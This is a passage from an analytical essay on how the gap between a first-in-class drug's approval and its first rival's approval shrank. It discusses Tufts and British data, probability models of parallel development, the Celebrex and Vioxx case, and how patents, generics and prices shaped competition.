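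Slow approval therefore lengthened many American gaps, but the difference was as large for statins and antidepressants in the late 1980s as for the two classes from the 1970s, and it disappeared only in the two most recent classes. Its disappearance could account for about one year of the nine-year fall in the median. The evidence for the 1970s is thin, though, because the only two classes that can be checked had fairly short gaps. The British list has no good match for the classes that took ten years or more, and some of those may have had delays like that of beta-blockers.

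### The British series and Kettler's ten drugs

Towse and Leighton's British averages place most of the fall a decade earlier than the American data do, but that timing depends on how they classified beta-blockers. Their average for the 1970s, 2.5 years, combines two classes, H2 blockers at 4.9 years and cardioselective beta-blockers, which act mainly on the heart, at 0.1. Towse and Leighton separated the cardioselective drugs from other beta-blockers, whereas DiMasi and Paquette put all beta-blockers together. On DiMasi and Paquette's definition, the British average for the 1970s would be 4.9 years, based on H2 blockers alone.

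The average for the 1980s also depends heavily on one drug, the antiviral Zovirax, which had no British rival for 12.3 years. Including it raises the average from 2.6 years to 4.0. The median, which is less sensitive to outliers, fell from 4.9 years for the 1960s to 3.2 for the 1980s and 1.7 for the 1990s, a drop of about two-thirds overall. The series has the same weaknesses as the American one, since it includes only classes with more than one drug, and classes from the 1990s had at most eight years or so to gain a rival. But it shows that the gap also fell in a country where American approval delays played no part.

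The chart of ten drugs in Kettler's *Competition Through Innovation, Innovation Through Competition* (1998) is much weaker evidence. It came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter. It starts with Inderal, followed by Tagamet, and no drug on it has a longer gap than the one before. All ten are also first-in-class drugs on the Tufts list, so the chart is not independent confirmation. It is also selective. Between Inderal and Tagamet, DiMasi and Paquette recorded seven other classes, with gaps of 0.7 to 21.6 years, and the chart omits all of them.

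### Who paid for the research

Most of this research comes from two centres that accept money from the drug industry. In *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, DiMasi and Faden disclosed a grant from the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the industry's main American trade group, and said they had worked independently of it. They also disclosed that drug companies and trade associations help fund the Tufts centre, and that DiMasi had consulted for the industry and appeared as an expert witness in lawsuits involving drug companies. The German drug company Bayer paid for Kettler's paper, which argued against European proposals to discourage me-too drugs. Her employer, the Office of Health Economics, received an annual grant from the British industry's trade association.

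The industry benefits from evidence that rivals arrive quickly, because it suggests competition already limits what the maker of a breakthrough drug can earn. It also benefits from the finding that follow-on drugs come from a race. The main protection against bias is that DiMasi and Paquette published the names and approval dates for all 72 classes, so anyone can recalculate the gaps. They also dropped two outliers, which made the fall look smaller. Bias would be harder to detect in how they grouped drugs into classes and chose which classes to include, and an independent researcher could add the most by checking those choices.

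### A more cautious estimate

Some of the fall remains even under several unfavourable assumptions at once. For the 1960s and 1970s together, the median lag without the two outliers is 8.7 years, or about 7.7 after subtracting a year for slow American approval. For the late 1990s, the median rises to about 2.5 years if we leave out the two hormones and the third-generation quinolones and assume that all five possible rivals in the pipeline eventually arrived after long gaps. The 4.7 years for 1998–2004, from a group of classes with a longer follow-up, is a reasonable upper limit for the recent period.

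On these assumptions, the typical gap fell from about eight years to somewhere between two and a half and five, a drop of roughly 40 to 70%, compared with 88% in the headline figures. The fall is real, but "a year or two" overstates how fast rivals usually arrive. The estimate covers only drugs that eventually had a rival. For a new drug that treats a rare disease, the most likely outcome may still be that no rival ever arrives.

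## How parallel development shortens the gap

When a second drug reaches the market after the first, its maker must have started later or taken longer, and often both. If the first company starts at time s₁ and needs d₁ years to win approval, and the second starts at s₂ and needs d₂ years, then:

gap = (s₂ − s₁) + (d₂ − d₁)

The first bracket is how much later the second company started, and the second is how much longer it took to reach approval. Either can be negative. Smith Kline began the work that led to Tagamet in 1964, and Glaxo turned to histamine a little over eight years later, in the autumn of 1972. But Glaxo then took about two and a half years less to win American approval, so the gap between the two approvals was 5.8 years.

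Under post-approval imitation, the second company starts when the first drug wins approval, or later. This means s₂ is at least s₁ + d₁, so the first company's development time cancels out and the gap is at least d₂, the rival's entire development time. Drugs take an average of 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval, so imitation would produce a gap roughly like the 1970s median of about a decade. Followers can sometimes develop a drug faster than the leader did, but they are unlikely to do so in a year or two.

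Parallel development sets no minimum gap between the first drug and its rival. If two companies start in the same month and take equally long, the gap is zero, even if both take 15 years. If the rival starts a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the gap shrinks by a year, as long as the rival still finishes second. So the gap could shrink by several years without anyone developing drugs any faster.

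### How far along the rivals were

DiMasi and Paquette tested this by looking up how far along each follow-on drug was when the FDA approved the first drug in its class. The table gives the share that had reached each stage. The last row comes from Mezher's account of the later Tufts study, and the final column repeats the median gaps for comparison.

| First drug approved in | Synthesised | Tested in humans | In Phase II or beyond | In Phase III or beyond | Median gap (years) |
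|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 3% | 3% | 7.2 |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 10% | 13% | 10.2 |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 31% | 11% | 7.2 |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 48% | 39% | 4.1 |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 45% | 3.0 |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 83% | 67% | 1.2 |
| 2005–2011 | not given | 90% | 83% | 57% | 2.3 |

In the 1960s, seven of 42 follow-on drugs had been tested in humans by the time the first drug in their class won approval, and one of 35 had reached Phase III. For 1995–98, the counts were 22 of 23 and 14 of 21. The totals differ because DiMasi and Paquette lacked some dates, which also explains why the 1970s row has more drugs in Phase III than in Phase II. Only 12 of the late 1990s drugs had a known date of synthesis, so the 100% figure for synthesis in that row is less reliable than it looks.

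The gap depends only on when the next rival finishes, so counting classes instead of drugs is also useful. In the 1970s, 2 of 11 classes had at least one follow-on drug in Phase III when the first drug won approval. In 1995–98, 9 of 10 did. Mezher gives 73% for 2005–2011.

DiMasi and Paquette concluded from these figures that companies are usually in a race, and that the winner's drug gets called the breakthrough afterwards. That is probably right for recent decades, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the last two columns of the table measure nearly the same thing. Phase III trials and the FDA's review together usually take well over a year, so a rival approved 1.2 years after the leader must already have been in Phase III, or past it, when the leader was approved.

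Truncation affects these figures too. A company that started developing a rival drug from scratch after a first approval in 1996 had only about seven years to finish before the study ended, so an imitator working at an ordinary pace in the latest classes would not appear in the table. DiMasi and Paquette may be right that few companies enter a class late, but their data don't show whether the missing imitators had given up or were still developing their drugs.

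The classes from 1985–89 are a fairer test because the study followed them for at least 14 years, long enough for many imitators to arrive. Even so, companies had tested 67% of the follow-on drugs in these classes in humans by the time the first drug won approval, compared with 27% in the 1970s. So most of the shift towards parallel development was real, and much of it had happened by the end of the 1980s.

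The later figures vary more than the table suggests. Mezher reports that 66% of follow-on drugs for 1998–2011 had reached Phase I and 42% had reached Phase III. Since the shares for 2005–2011 are 90% and 57%, the shares for 1998–2004 must have been lower than 66% and 42%. This fits the longer median gap of 4.7 years that Applied Clinical Trials reported for the 1998–2004 classes, and their longer follow-up, which gave late starters time to be counted. The true share of rivals already in human trials is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths.

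### Which company was ahead at the start

A rival could finish just behind the leader after trailing it at every stage, so patent dates reveal more about the race than a short gap does. In *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, DiMasi and Faden added patent filings to the development histories. For about half of the follow-on drugs, the company had filed a patent before the maker of the first-in-class drug did. Nearly one in three follow-on drugs entered clinical testing before the first-in-class drug.

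Half of follow-on drugs had an earlier patent filing than the first drug approved in their class, which is what we would expect if the order of filing had no bearing on the order of approval. Entering human trials first does seem to help, since only a third of follow-on drugs entered them before the drug that was approved first, but it doesn't guarantee being first to market.

These results rule out simple copying for the half of follow-on drugs that had an earlier patent than the first-in-class drug. They are weaker evidence about the other half, because a rival can imitate a project that is still unfinished, as Glaxo did after Black's lecture. Rivals can therefore be racing and imitating at the same time. The data show that they seldom wait for an approval, but not that they work out the same idea independently.

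### How close a race should be

Companies that start together will rarely finish together, because some have more trouble than others. Suppose two companies begin on the same day and both drugs succeed. Their development times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of two years, which means that about two-thirds of such programmes finish within two years of the average. The difference between the two finishing times then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 years. Ignoring which company wins, the average size of that difference is:

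expected gap = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13 × σ

With σ equal to two years, the expected gap is about 2.3 years. This gap does not depend on the average development time, so two companies that each need 12 years on average have the same expected gap as two that each need six, provided σ is the same.

The expected gap between the first and second companies to finish falls from 1.7 years when three companies develop a drug in parallel to 1.3 years with five and 1.1 with ten. The effect of adding companies diminishes quickly because the first to finish in a large group is likely to be unusually fast, and few others will be as lucky.

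In the same model, if the second company begins two years after the first, the expected gap rises only from 2.3 years to 2.8. Two years is small compared with the luck involved, so the later company still wins about a quarter of the time. If it begins five years late, it wins only about 4% of the time and the expected gap is 5.1 years. A short delay therefore adds little to the expected gap, while a delay of many years produces a gap about as long as the delay itself. That may be why the gap fell so far when rivals went from starting a decade apart to starting within a few years of each other.

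The two-year standard deviation is an assumption, and the results scale with it. If it were three years, two companies would finish 3.4 years apart on average. Real development times probably have a longer tail of very slow programmes than a bell curve does. So the model can't predict the gap for any particular class, but it shows that gaps of one to three years need no special explanation once several companies are working at the same time.

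### When most programmes fail

So far every runner has finished, whereas about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If each of N programmes succeeds with probability p, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that every programme fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one succeeds. The table assumes a 10% success rate and the same two-year standard deviation as before.

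| Programmes | None succeeds | Exactly one succeeds | At least two succeed | Average gap when at least two succeed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 12% | 27% | 61% | 1.9 |
| 40 | 1% | 7% | 92% | 1.6 |

In this model, going from ten programmes to 20 raises the chance of a second drug from 26% to 61%, but shortens the average gap by only about two months. Most of the added programmes fail, so when there is a second drug, there are usually still only two or three in total. Crowding therefore mainly affects whether the first drug ever gets a rival. The Tufts medians leave out drugs without a rival, so they would miss most of that effect.

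Ten programmes aimed at the same target are more likely to produce one success than two. The lack of a rival to a first-in-class drug is therefore weak evidence that nobody else tried, since several companies may have worked on that target and failed.

### Doubts that rivals share

The calculation assumes that each programme succeeds or fails independently, but rivals working on the same target share one large risk. If blocking the target does not treat the disease, they all fail, however good their molecules are.

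Suppose all the programmes share a target that has a 25% chance of being right, and that if it is, each molecule has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall. With ten programmes, the chance of at least two successes is 24%, compared with 26% if the programmes were independent. With 20, it is 25% instead of 61%. Adding more programmes cannot raise it above 25%, because there is a 75% chance that the target is wrong and they all fail.

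The bigger change comes after the first success. If ten programmes are independent, a class with one successful drug gets a second 41% of the time. If they share the risk that the target is wrong, this rises to 96%, because the first success shows that the target was right, which was the main uncertainty. More of the rivals then succeed too, so the average gap falls from 2.1 years to 1.5. With shared risk, most targets yield no drugs, and the few that work yield several close together.

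DiMasi and Paquette argued against hindering follow-on drugs partly because the more companies work in an area, the more likely it is that at least one will find an acceptable drug. This argument is strong if the risks are independent, since ten programmes then have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 41% for five. It is weaker if the companies share the doubt about the target, because extra programmes protect against a toxic or ineffective molecule but not against a mistaken target. The chances are then 25% for ten programmes and 23% for five.

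The two kinds of risk are also harder to separate in practice. Smith Kline got rid of metiamide's side effect by changing one part of the molecule. Other side effects come from acting on the target itself, so every drug in the class may cause them.

### Celebrex and Vioxx

The painkillers Celebrex and Vioxx illustrate most of this. Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, relieve pain by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, but they can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Witter (1998), in *Medical Officer Review*, the FDA's assessment of Celebrex, traced the evidence for a second form of the enzyme to studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Scientists then proposed that this second form, COX-2, caused pain and inflammation, while the first, COX-1, protected the stomach. If so, a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain without causing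 ulcers.

Celebrex came from Searle, then part of Monsanto, and Vioxx came from Merck. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), the company began its programme because the theory predicted a safer painkiller. Searle relied on the same prediction, so both programmes would have failed if COX-2 had little to do with arthritis pain. Witter told readers of his review to keep asking "whether we are testing a drug, a theory, or both", and noted that the biology already looked more complicated than the original theory. For example, researchers had unexpectedly found COX-2 in the healthy kidney and brain.

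The November 1998 date for Merck's application comes from a timeline by the law firm Bagolie Friedman, *Chronology* (2005). The other dates come from Witter and from DiMasi and Paquette's class list.

| | Celebrex | Vioxx | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to the FDA | 29 June 1998 | November 1998 | 4 to 5 months |
| Length of review | 6 months | About 6 months | Close to zero |
| Approval | 31 December 1998 | 20 May 1999 | 4.6 months |

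The two-term split works for any stage of development, including the last one, FDA review. Merck applied for approval four to five months after Searle, and the FDA took about equally long to review both drugs, so the whole gap between their approvals came from Merck applying later.

That outcome depended on the regulator as well as the companies. The New York Times' *Painkiller To Get Quick FDA Review* reported that Searle's Celebrex, then called Celebra, had received a priority review. Such reviews took about six months, compared with about a year for standard ones. If only Merck's Vioxx had gone through a standard review, the gap would have been 10 or 11 months. If only Celebrex had, Vioxx would have reached the market about a month before it and would be the first in its class on the Tufts list.

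Merck was developing Vioxx well before the FDA approved Celebrex. The two approvals were 140 days apart, too little time to find a molecule, test it and get it through review. Merck's application included year-long studies of arthritis patients, which must have begun by November 1997, more than a year before Celebrex was approved and at least seven months before Searle applied. About 3,600 patients with osteoarthritis took Vioxx in the Phase II and III trials that supported the application. BioCentury's *Celebrex celecoxib COX-2 inhibitor* (1998) reported results from two large Celebrex trials in the same month that Merck applied. By then Merck had finished its own trials, though it may have heard earlier Celebrex results.

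The sources do not give the date on which either company began, so they don't show how much of the gap between the two drugs came from different starting dates and how much from different development speeds. If Merck started a year after Searle, for example, it must have developed its drug about seven months faster. But the starting dates can't have been many years apart, because neither company could have aimed at COX-2 before scientists had evidence that the enzyme existed.

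The FDA first approved Celebrex for arthritis, whereas it approved Vioxx for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Witter had found that Celebrex worked against dental pain, but that trials after other kinds of surgery did not confirm its effect. Vioxx was therefore the first drug of its class on the American market for acute pain. The gap is measured between drugs, regardless of use, so Merck's Vioxx still counts as second.

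Some of the shared risk remained after both drugs were approved. In January 1999 Merck began a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious stomach problems were 54% less common on Vioxx, as the theory predicted. But serious events involving blood clots, mainly heart attacks, occurred at a rate of 1.67 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. It also acknowledged that, in theory, any highly selective COX-2 blocker might promote clots by suppressing a substance that prevents clotting while leaving one that encourages it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

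When the FDA approved Vioxx, Celebrex had been on the market for less than five months, too short a time for its use to reveal a cardiovascular risk. A company that had waited for several years of experience with Celebrex could have designed its trials to test for that risk from the beginning.

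## Why rivals choose the same target at the same time

Searle and Merck finished their COX-2 drugs less than five months apart, too close for either to have copied the other's approved drug. But Merck may have been racing Searle, borrowing from it or reading the same journals. Which of these happened matters for how long a lead lasts, because a company can keep its own laboratory work secret for a while but can't hide a discovery that a university has already published.

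### What a competitor can see, and when

Evidence about a target usually becomes public in stages, starting with published biology, which often comes decades before the rest. A paper might report that an enzyme is unusually active in inflamed joints. Every company then knows that the target exists and may matter, but not whether acting on it would help patients or whether any molecule could do so.

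Genetic evidence is stronger because it comes from people who have the disease. Cystic fibrosis is caused by a faulty protein called CFTR. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) traces the growth of research on CFTR to about 1976, when geneticists were studying families to find genetic markers inherited along with the disease. Researchers identified the protein in the 1980s. From then on every company knew which protein to fix, but regulators did not approve Kalydeco, a drug that acts on it, until 2012.

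A patent application is often the first sign that a particular competitor has found promising molecules. Companies apply while still in the discovery stage, according to the online appendix to *Developing Novel Drugs* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2018). Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, although the United States kept those filed before late 2000 secret until it granted the patent. Patents, papers and company documents usually reveal both how a drug works and which disease it might treat (Krieger, 2021, *Trials and Terminations*).

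When a company begins human trials, its rivals learn that the compound passed animal tests and that the company thinks it is worth the cost of testing in people. Public registries now list the drug and the disease. Early trials mostly test safety, but they can also show signs that a drug works, as Black's experiment did when burimamide suppressed stomach acid in a volunteer.

Phase II gives the first real evidence that acting on the target helps patients. Krieger cites figures showing that 32% of projects in Phase II go on to Phase III and 16% reach approval, so getting through Phase II raises a drug's chance of approval from about one in six to one in two. Companies tend to announce these results in press releases, but the detailed data may take years to appear, if the company publishes them at all.

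Approval adds the regulator's judgement and shows what kind of trial was enough to win it. Sales then show how large the market is.

We can check the timing of these signals against the gap. If a signal appears x years before the first approval, and a rival starts work then and needs d years, the gap is d − x. The table assumes that d is 12 years. The timings are rough, and the Phase II figure is an assumption. The figure for the first human trial comes from McNamee and colleagues, who found an average of 9.4 years between first trial and approval for the drugs they studied.

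| Signal | What it tells a rival | Years before first approval | Gap if the rival starts then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published biology | The target exists and may matter | 20 or more | None, since either company could finish first |
| Genetic evidence | The target plays a part in the disease in people | Often 20 or more | None, for the same reason |
| Patent publication | A competitor has promising molecules | About 10 | About 2 years |
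| First human trial | A molecule has passed animal tests | About 9 | About 3 years |
| Phase II results | Acting on the target seems to help patients | About 4 | About 8 years |
| Approval | The regulator accepts the evidence | 0 | 12 years |

A gap of two or three years therefore implies that the rival started by the time of the leader's first human trial, unless it worked much faster than the leader. If it had waited for Phase II results, it would have finished about eight years behind. So most recent rivals must have committed to the target on weak evidence, before anyone knew whether it would work. A short gap doesn't show which early signal they acted on, because a company that read a rival's patent and one that read a university's paper could both finish about two years after the leader.

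### When the science matures

If companies respond separately to published biology, their timing should follow the state of the research. McNamee and colleagues studied 138 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010–2014. For each drug they counted the papers about its target in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For 102 of the drugs, the running total of papers followed an S-shaped curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

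log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the eventual total, r is the field's growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of its growth. Growth accelerates most 1.32/r years before the midpoint, which McNamee and colleagues call the initiation point, and slows most sharply 1.32/r years after the midpoint, which they call the established point. They suggest that publication slows then because researchers have answered most of the basic questions about the target.

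Research on the median target reached its initiation point in 1974 and its established point 25 years later. The median drug was approved 36 years after initiation, compared with 22 and 25 years in two earlier studies that McNamee and colleagues cite, which counted from a single key publication. No drug in the sample was approved before research on its target was established, and 73 of the 102 had not entered human trials by then. Those 73 spent an average of 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for the other 29.

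McNamee and colleagues give this number as 72 in their results and 73 in their discussion. In their table, the rows for different kinds of molecule add up to 73, while the rows for first-in-class and follow-on drugs add up to 72. One drug was probably put in the wrong group in one of the counts. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, since 73 and 29 add up to 102, but the difference is too small to matter.

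These results are consistent with companies responding separately to the same research. If several companies wait for that research to mature, they'll start trials at about the same time without having to watch each other. Of the 53 first-in-class drugs in the sample, 35 entered trials after the established point, as we would expect if timing depended on the research. So did 37 of the 49 follow-on drugs. On average, first-in-class drugs entered trials 4.1 years after that point and follow-on drugs 5.5 years after it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, most of the follow-on drugs in the sample are not rivals of the first-in-class drugs in it, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between direct rivals.

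The three-year difference in trial times is weaker evidence than it looks. Every drug in the sample won approval within the same five years, so a drug that spent longer in trials must have entered them earlier. Suppose two drugs were approved in 2012 and both their targets became established in 2002. If one spent eight years in trials and the other 12, the first entered trials in 2004, after its target was established, and the second in 2000, before. Slow drugs will therefore tend to fall into the "before" group even if the maturity of the science has no effect on speed. It's unclear how much of the three-year difference this explains. McNamee and colleagues also warn that they studied only drugs that succeeded and that their data don't establish cause and effect.

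Research on a typical target took 25 years to mature, and nothing dramatic happens in the year it passes the established point. Maturity could therefore explain why several companies took up a target in the same decade, but not why they finished within a year or two of each other. COX-2 was different because a distinct discovery gave every company the same earliest starting date.

### Race, imitation or common response

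DiMasi and Paquette describe what happens as a development race. In economics, "race" often means more than two companies working at the same time. In the textbook version, only the first company to finish gets a reward, so whenever one speeds up, the others have to follow. They spend far more than they would if they could all agree to slow down, and in the extreme case the extra spending uses up the whole value of the prize.

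Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested this version. Cockburn described the work in a chapter of Sussex and Marchant's *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999) and compared a race to the Klondike gold rush. When someone finds gold, everyone rushes to the same place, and every nugget one prospector digs up leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works like that, companies should increase their spending on a field at the same time, and one company's success should make the others less successful.

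Ten companies, five American and five European, gave Cockburn and Henderson confidential records covering about 20 years. The companies together accounted for about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records showed spending on narrow programmes, such as ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure. Cockburn and Henderson measured output by counting important patents, meaning those filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. To find out when new science had prompted companies to start work, they tracked down the 100 most cited life sciences papers from each year.

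*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) found that neither prediction held. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before, and competitors' spending added almost nothing. Spending was only weakly correlated across companies after adjusting for their common responses to outside events. A company whose competitors produced 10% more patents per research dollar than average produced about 2% more itself, whereas in a gold rush it would have produced fewer. Cockburn and Henderson took this to mean that companies learn from each other's research.

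The evidence is against a winner-take-all race in drug discovery, but it doesn't rule out rivalry. The study covered only ten companies and stopped before human trials, where competition may work differently. Cockburn also pointed out that a company that starts too far behind may sensibly give up, in which case competitors' spending would not rise together. Annual spending may also fail to show rivalry because companies typically fund a programme steadily for three to five years. A rival could have prompted the decision to start a programme without visibly affecting its later budget.

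DiMasi and Paquette use "race" in a milder sense, to mean that several companies work on the same kind of drug at once. Industry managers told them that finishing first had become less important than having the most attractive drug in the class. This kind of race is compatible with companies having chosen the target separately.

Critics of me-too drugs see imitation and duplicated effort in the same record. Their complaint can apply even before the FDA has approved anything, because a company that knows two others are well ahead with the same target may be developing a drug that adds little for patients. Defenders can reply that companies seldom know where they will finish, because early timetables are often too optimistic and similar drugs can fail for different reasons. Both points are reasonable, since a company may choose a target because someone else is working on it, without knowing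 that it will finish second.

The disagreement matters for proposals to make companies prove each new drug's worth against others in its class. DiMasi and Paquette object that rivals' approvals could change the test partway through a drug's development, possibly more than once. Such comparisons can also be expensive. DiMasi and Paquette cite one trial of several blood pressure treatments that took eight years and cost about $125 million. A more modest rule would limit the comparison to the one or two most similar drugs. This would cut the cost, but rivals' approvals could still change the test during development.

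Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou suggest a financial reason to follow others. In their model, a company chooses between a me-too drug that always works and a novel one that pays more but may fail. Suppose the me-too drug earns $100 million and the novel drug earns $400 million with a 30% chance of success. The novel drug is worth more on average, at $120 million. But if it fails, the company may have to raise money from outside investors for its next project, which is expensive because they know less about its drugs than it does. The company may therefore prefer the certain $100 million. In reality, me-too drugs can fail too, especially when the target is still unproven, so the model better explains why companies crowd into validated targets than why they choose the same unproven one.

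They also had trouble telling a copy from a coincidence. They measured a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drugs, and they preferred to include only earlier drugs that had already reached Phase I. Otherwise they might have treated two independent, simultaneous projects as an original and a copy just because one became public slightly sooner.

### What companies do when a rival fails

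What companies do after a competitor's drug fails is another test of whether they watch each other. A company should carry on if it cares mainly about winning the market, but consider stopping if it sees the failure mainly as evidence against the target.

Krieger used records of all clinical development projects from 1997 to 2014 to compare the two effects. He measured how much more likely a company was to end a Phase II project after a competitor's drug failed in Phase II or III.

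| What the failed drug shared with the company's own project | Change in the rate at which companies ended projects |
|---|---|
| Same target and same disease | More than doubled |
| Same target, different disease | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different target | No change on average |

When a competitor for the same patients dropped out, companies became more likely to continue their own trials only if they had few other competitors. Learning that the target might be wrong had a much larger effect on that decision. Companies therefore watch each other closely during trials, but more to learn about the target than to beat each other.

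When one company's drug fails, rivals may quickly stop trials of their own drugs against the same target. In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the failure of a competitor's drug in a similar setting. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

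Drugs aimed at the wrong target would all eventually fail, even if no company paid attention to the others. Krieger tried to rule out this explanation by focusing on projects that were less likely to have ended on their own, and he found the same result. He estimated that if companies had not learned from one another, they would have continued Phase II projects for another 1,683 quarters in total, or 3.7% longer, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

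His model also suggests a less obvious reason for companies to choose the same target. Suppose a company would have to spend $60 million to find out whether its drug works. It has a 25% chance of success, and success would be worth $220 million. On average it would lose $5 million, so it should not start. Now suppose a rival is testing a drug for the same target and will report its results after the company has spent only $10 million:

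- Half the time the rival fails. The company's own chance drops to 5%, so it stops, having lost $10 million.
- Half the time the rival succeeds. The company's chance rises to 45%, and it spends the other $50 million. It will have to share the market, so success is now worth only $160 million.

expected return = ½ × (−10) + ½ × (0.45 × 160 − 60) = +$1 million

The project loses money if the company is alone but makes a little if it has a rival, because the company can learn from the rival's trial when to stop. The numbers are invented, but Krieger found signs of this in practice, as companies seemed more willing to test risky drugs when more competitors were working on the same target. This would bring companies to the same target at the same time even if none of them were copying or racing to be first.

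The evidence is about decisions to stop, though, and companies may choose targets for other reasons. A company could pick its target entirely from published biology and start tracking its competitors only once their trials produced results.

### Patents, prices and markets

DiMasi and Paquette list other changes that could have brought rivals closer together. Companies moved from screening compounds at random to designing drugs for a known target. This made it more useful to keep up with academic research, and companies that follow the same research are more likely to work on the same class of drugs. Biotechnology companies also multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s. Despite a wave of mergers, more companies won their first approval for a new drug, and output became less concentrated.

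DiMasi and Paquette offer several possible commercial explanations but don't estimate how much each contributed. The 1984 law on generics made it less attractive to enter a class late. Managed care, in which American health insurers restrict spending on treatment, made buyers more sensitive to price in the 1990s. More Americans also gained insurance for prescriptions, and the market grew.

The timing suggests that the commercial causes did not start the trend. All five classes in the 1980–84 cohort began before the generics law passed, and managed care came even later. Half of the follow-on drugs in those classes had already entered human trials by the time of the first approval, up from about a quarter in the 1970s. The law may have pushed companies to finish sooner or to drop projects that were running late, but it can't have influenced targets chosen years before. The move to targeted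 research fits the dates better, although many other things changed in the same years.

The best test of the effect of generics is Gilchrist's *Patents as a Spur to Subsequent Innovation?* (2016). He asked whether a class attracts more follow-on drugs when its first drug has longer before generics arrive. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a valuable drug may attract more rivals and also have a maker that fights harder to protect it. Instead, he used delays in the first drug's development, which shorten the patent time left after launch. He argued that these delays were unrelated to how attractive the class was. Each extra year of protection led to 0.2 more follow-on drugs.

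The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which argues that stronger patents encourage innovation, reports the same result as an increase of 18 to 25% for drugs released between 1987 and 2011 (ITIF, 2016). The two versions agree only if a typical class in the sample had about one follow-on drug.

Gilchrist found a stronger effect on follow-on drugs that were lesser clinical advances. This is some of the best evidence for the imitation reading, because it suggests that some companies enter a class only when the first drug will stay expensive long enough. Expected generics can discourage a company even if its drug works in a different way. An appendix to *Patents as a Spur to Subsequent Innovation?* quotes a Merck scientist on the insomnia drug Belsomra, which the company considered developing when generic copies of the best-selling Ambien were about to appear. He recalled that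 people asked "should we be working on this?" when so many medicines were available.

But Gilchrist counted follow-on drugs and did not measure how soon the first one arrived. A threat from generics could shorten the measured gap simply by discouraging late rivals. The 1984 law also restored part of the patent time companies had lost to testing, so it did not necessarily shorten the first drug's protection.

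Follow-on drugs also became cheaper relative to market leaders over the same period. In Britain, 14 of the 21 follow-on drugs launched between 1969 and 1979 cost more than 1.5 times as much as the market leader, according to Towse and Leighton's chapter in Sussex and Marchant. Of the 37 launched between 1990 and 1998, none cost that much, and 26 cost no more than the leader. In the United States, DiMasi found that 16 of 20 follow-on drugs launched in 1995–99 cost less than the price leader in their class, with an average discount of 26% across all 20. Companies that have to compete on price have good reason to launch before the market fills up, but prices may also have fallen because rivals were arriving sooner.

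Growing markets and a larger number of companies both make a second drug more likely, but neither obviously explains a much shorter gap. A bigger market makes it worthwhile to enter late as well as early. In the previous section's simple model, if companies start together, increasing their number from two to five shortens the expected gap by only about a year. For the gap to shrink by five years or more, rivals have to start closer together.

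### The same fall in other industries

Many of these explanations are specific to drugs, but competitors also began to arrive sooner elsewhere. Across the 46 American innovations that Agarwal and Gort studied, the average wait for a competitor fell from about 33 years to under 3.5 by 1967–86. Generics laws and managed care can't explain that fall. DiMasi and Paquette report that Agarwal and Gort considered the usual barriers to entry, such as high initial costs, and concluded that the fall had four main causes: skilled workers changed employers more often, technical information spread faster, more foreign companies could enter, and markets grew.

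All four could apply to drugs. Information and skilled people would help companies reach the same target at the same time, and foreign companies would add to the number working on it. But the dates don't match well. The typical gap for drug classes that began in the 1970s was about ten years, roughly three times the average that Agarwal and Gort found for a period that includes that decade. If general conditions were enough to bring in a competitor within 3.5 years, something specific to drugs must have held rivals back until the 1980s. Long development times can't be the whole reason, because drugs still took a long time to develop after the gap had shrunk. The older practice of screening compounds at random is a more likely explanation, because it gave companies less reason to converge on the same target.

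The comparison is rough. Agarwal and Gort measured when a competing company arrived in any industry, not when a second product was approved. Their 46 innovations also span about a century, so few fall in any one period.

Parallel development is well documented, but nobody has yet separated its causes. Doing so would require comparing when each company chose its target with the dates of the main public discoveries and of each rival's patents and trials. Starting dates should cluster after a discovery, whatever rivals have revealed, if companies respond separately to the science, and after a rival's disclosure if they imitate. Approval dates can't distinguish between these explanations, but companies' internal records might. Cockburn and Henderson persuaded ten companies to open theirs, so such a study is at least possible.

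## When followers develop faster than the leader

A company that starts work on a target late can still finish close behind the leader if it develops its drug faster. Glaxo, for example, started eight years behind Smith Kline and made up about two and a half of them. Today Chinese drug makers have the strongest reputation for making up time.

### What a follower can skip

A follower starts with a target, a way to test molecules against it and at least one molecule that works, all of which took Smith Kline's chemists years to get. The leader's trials then show roughly how strongly a drug has to act on the target, which side effects to look for, which patients benefit and what result satisfies the regulator.

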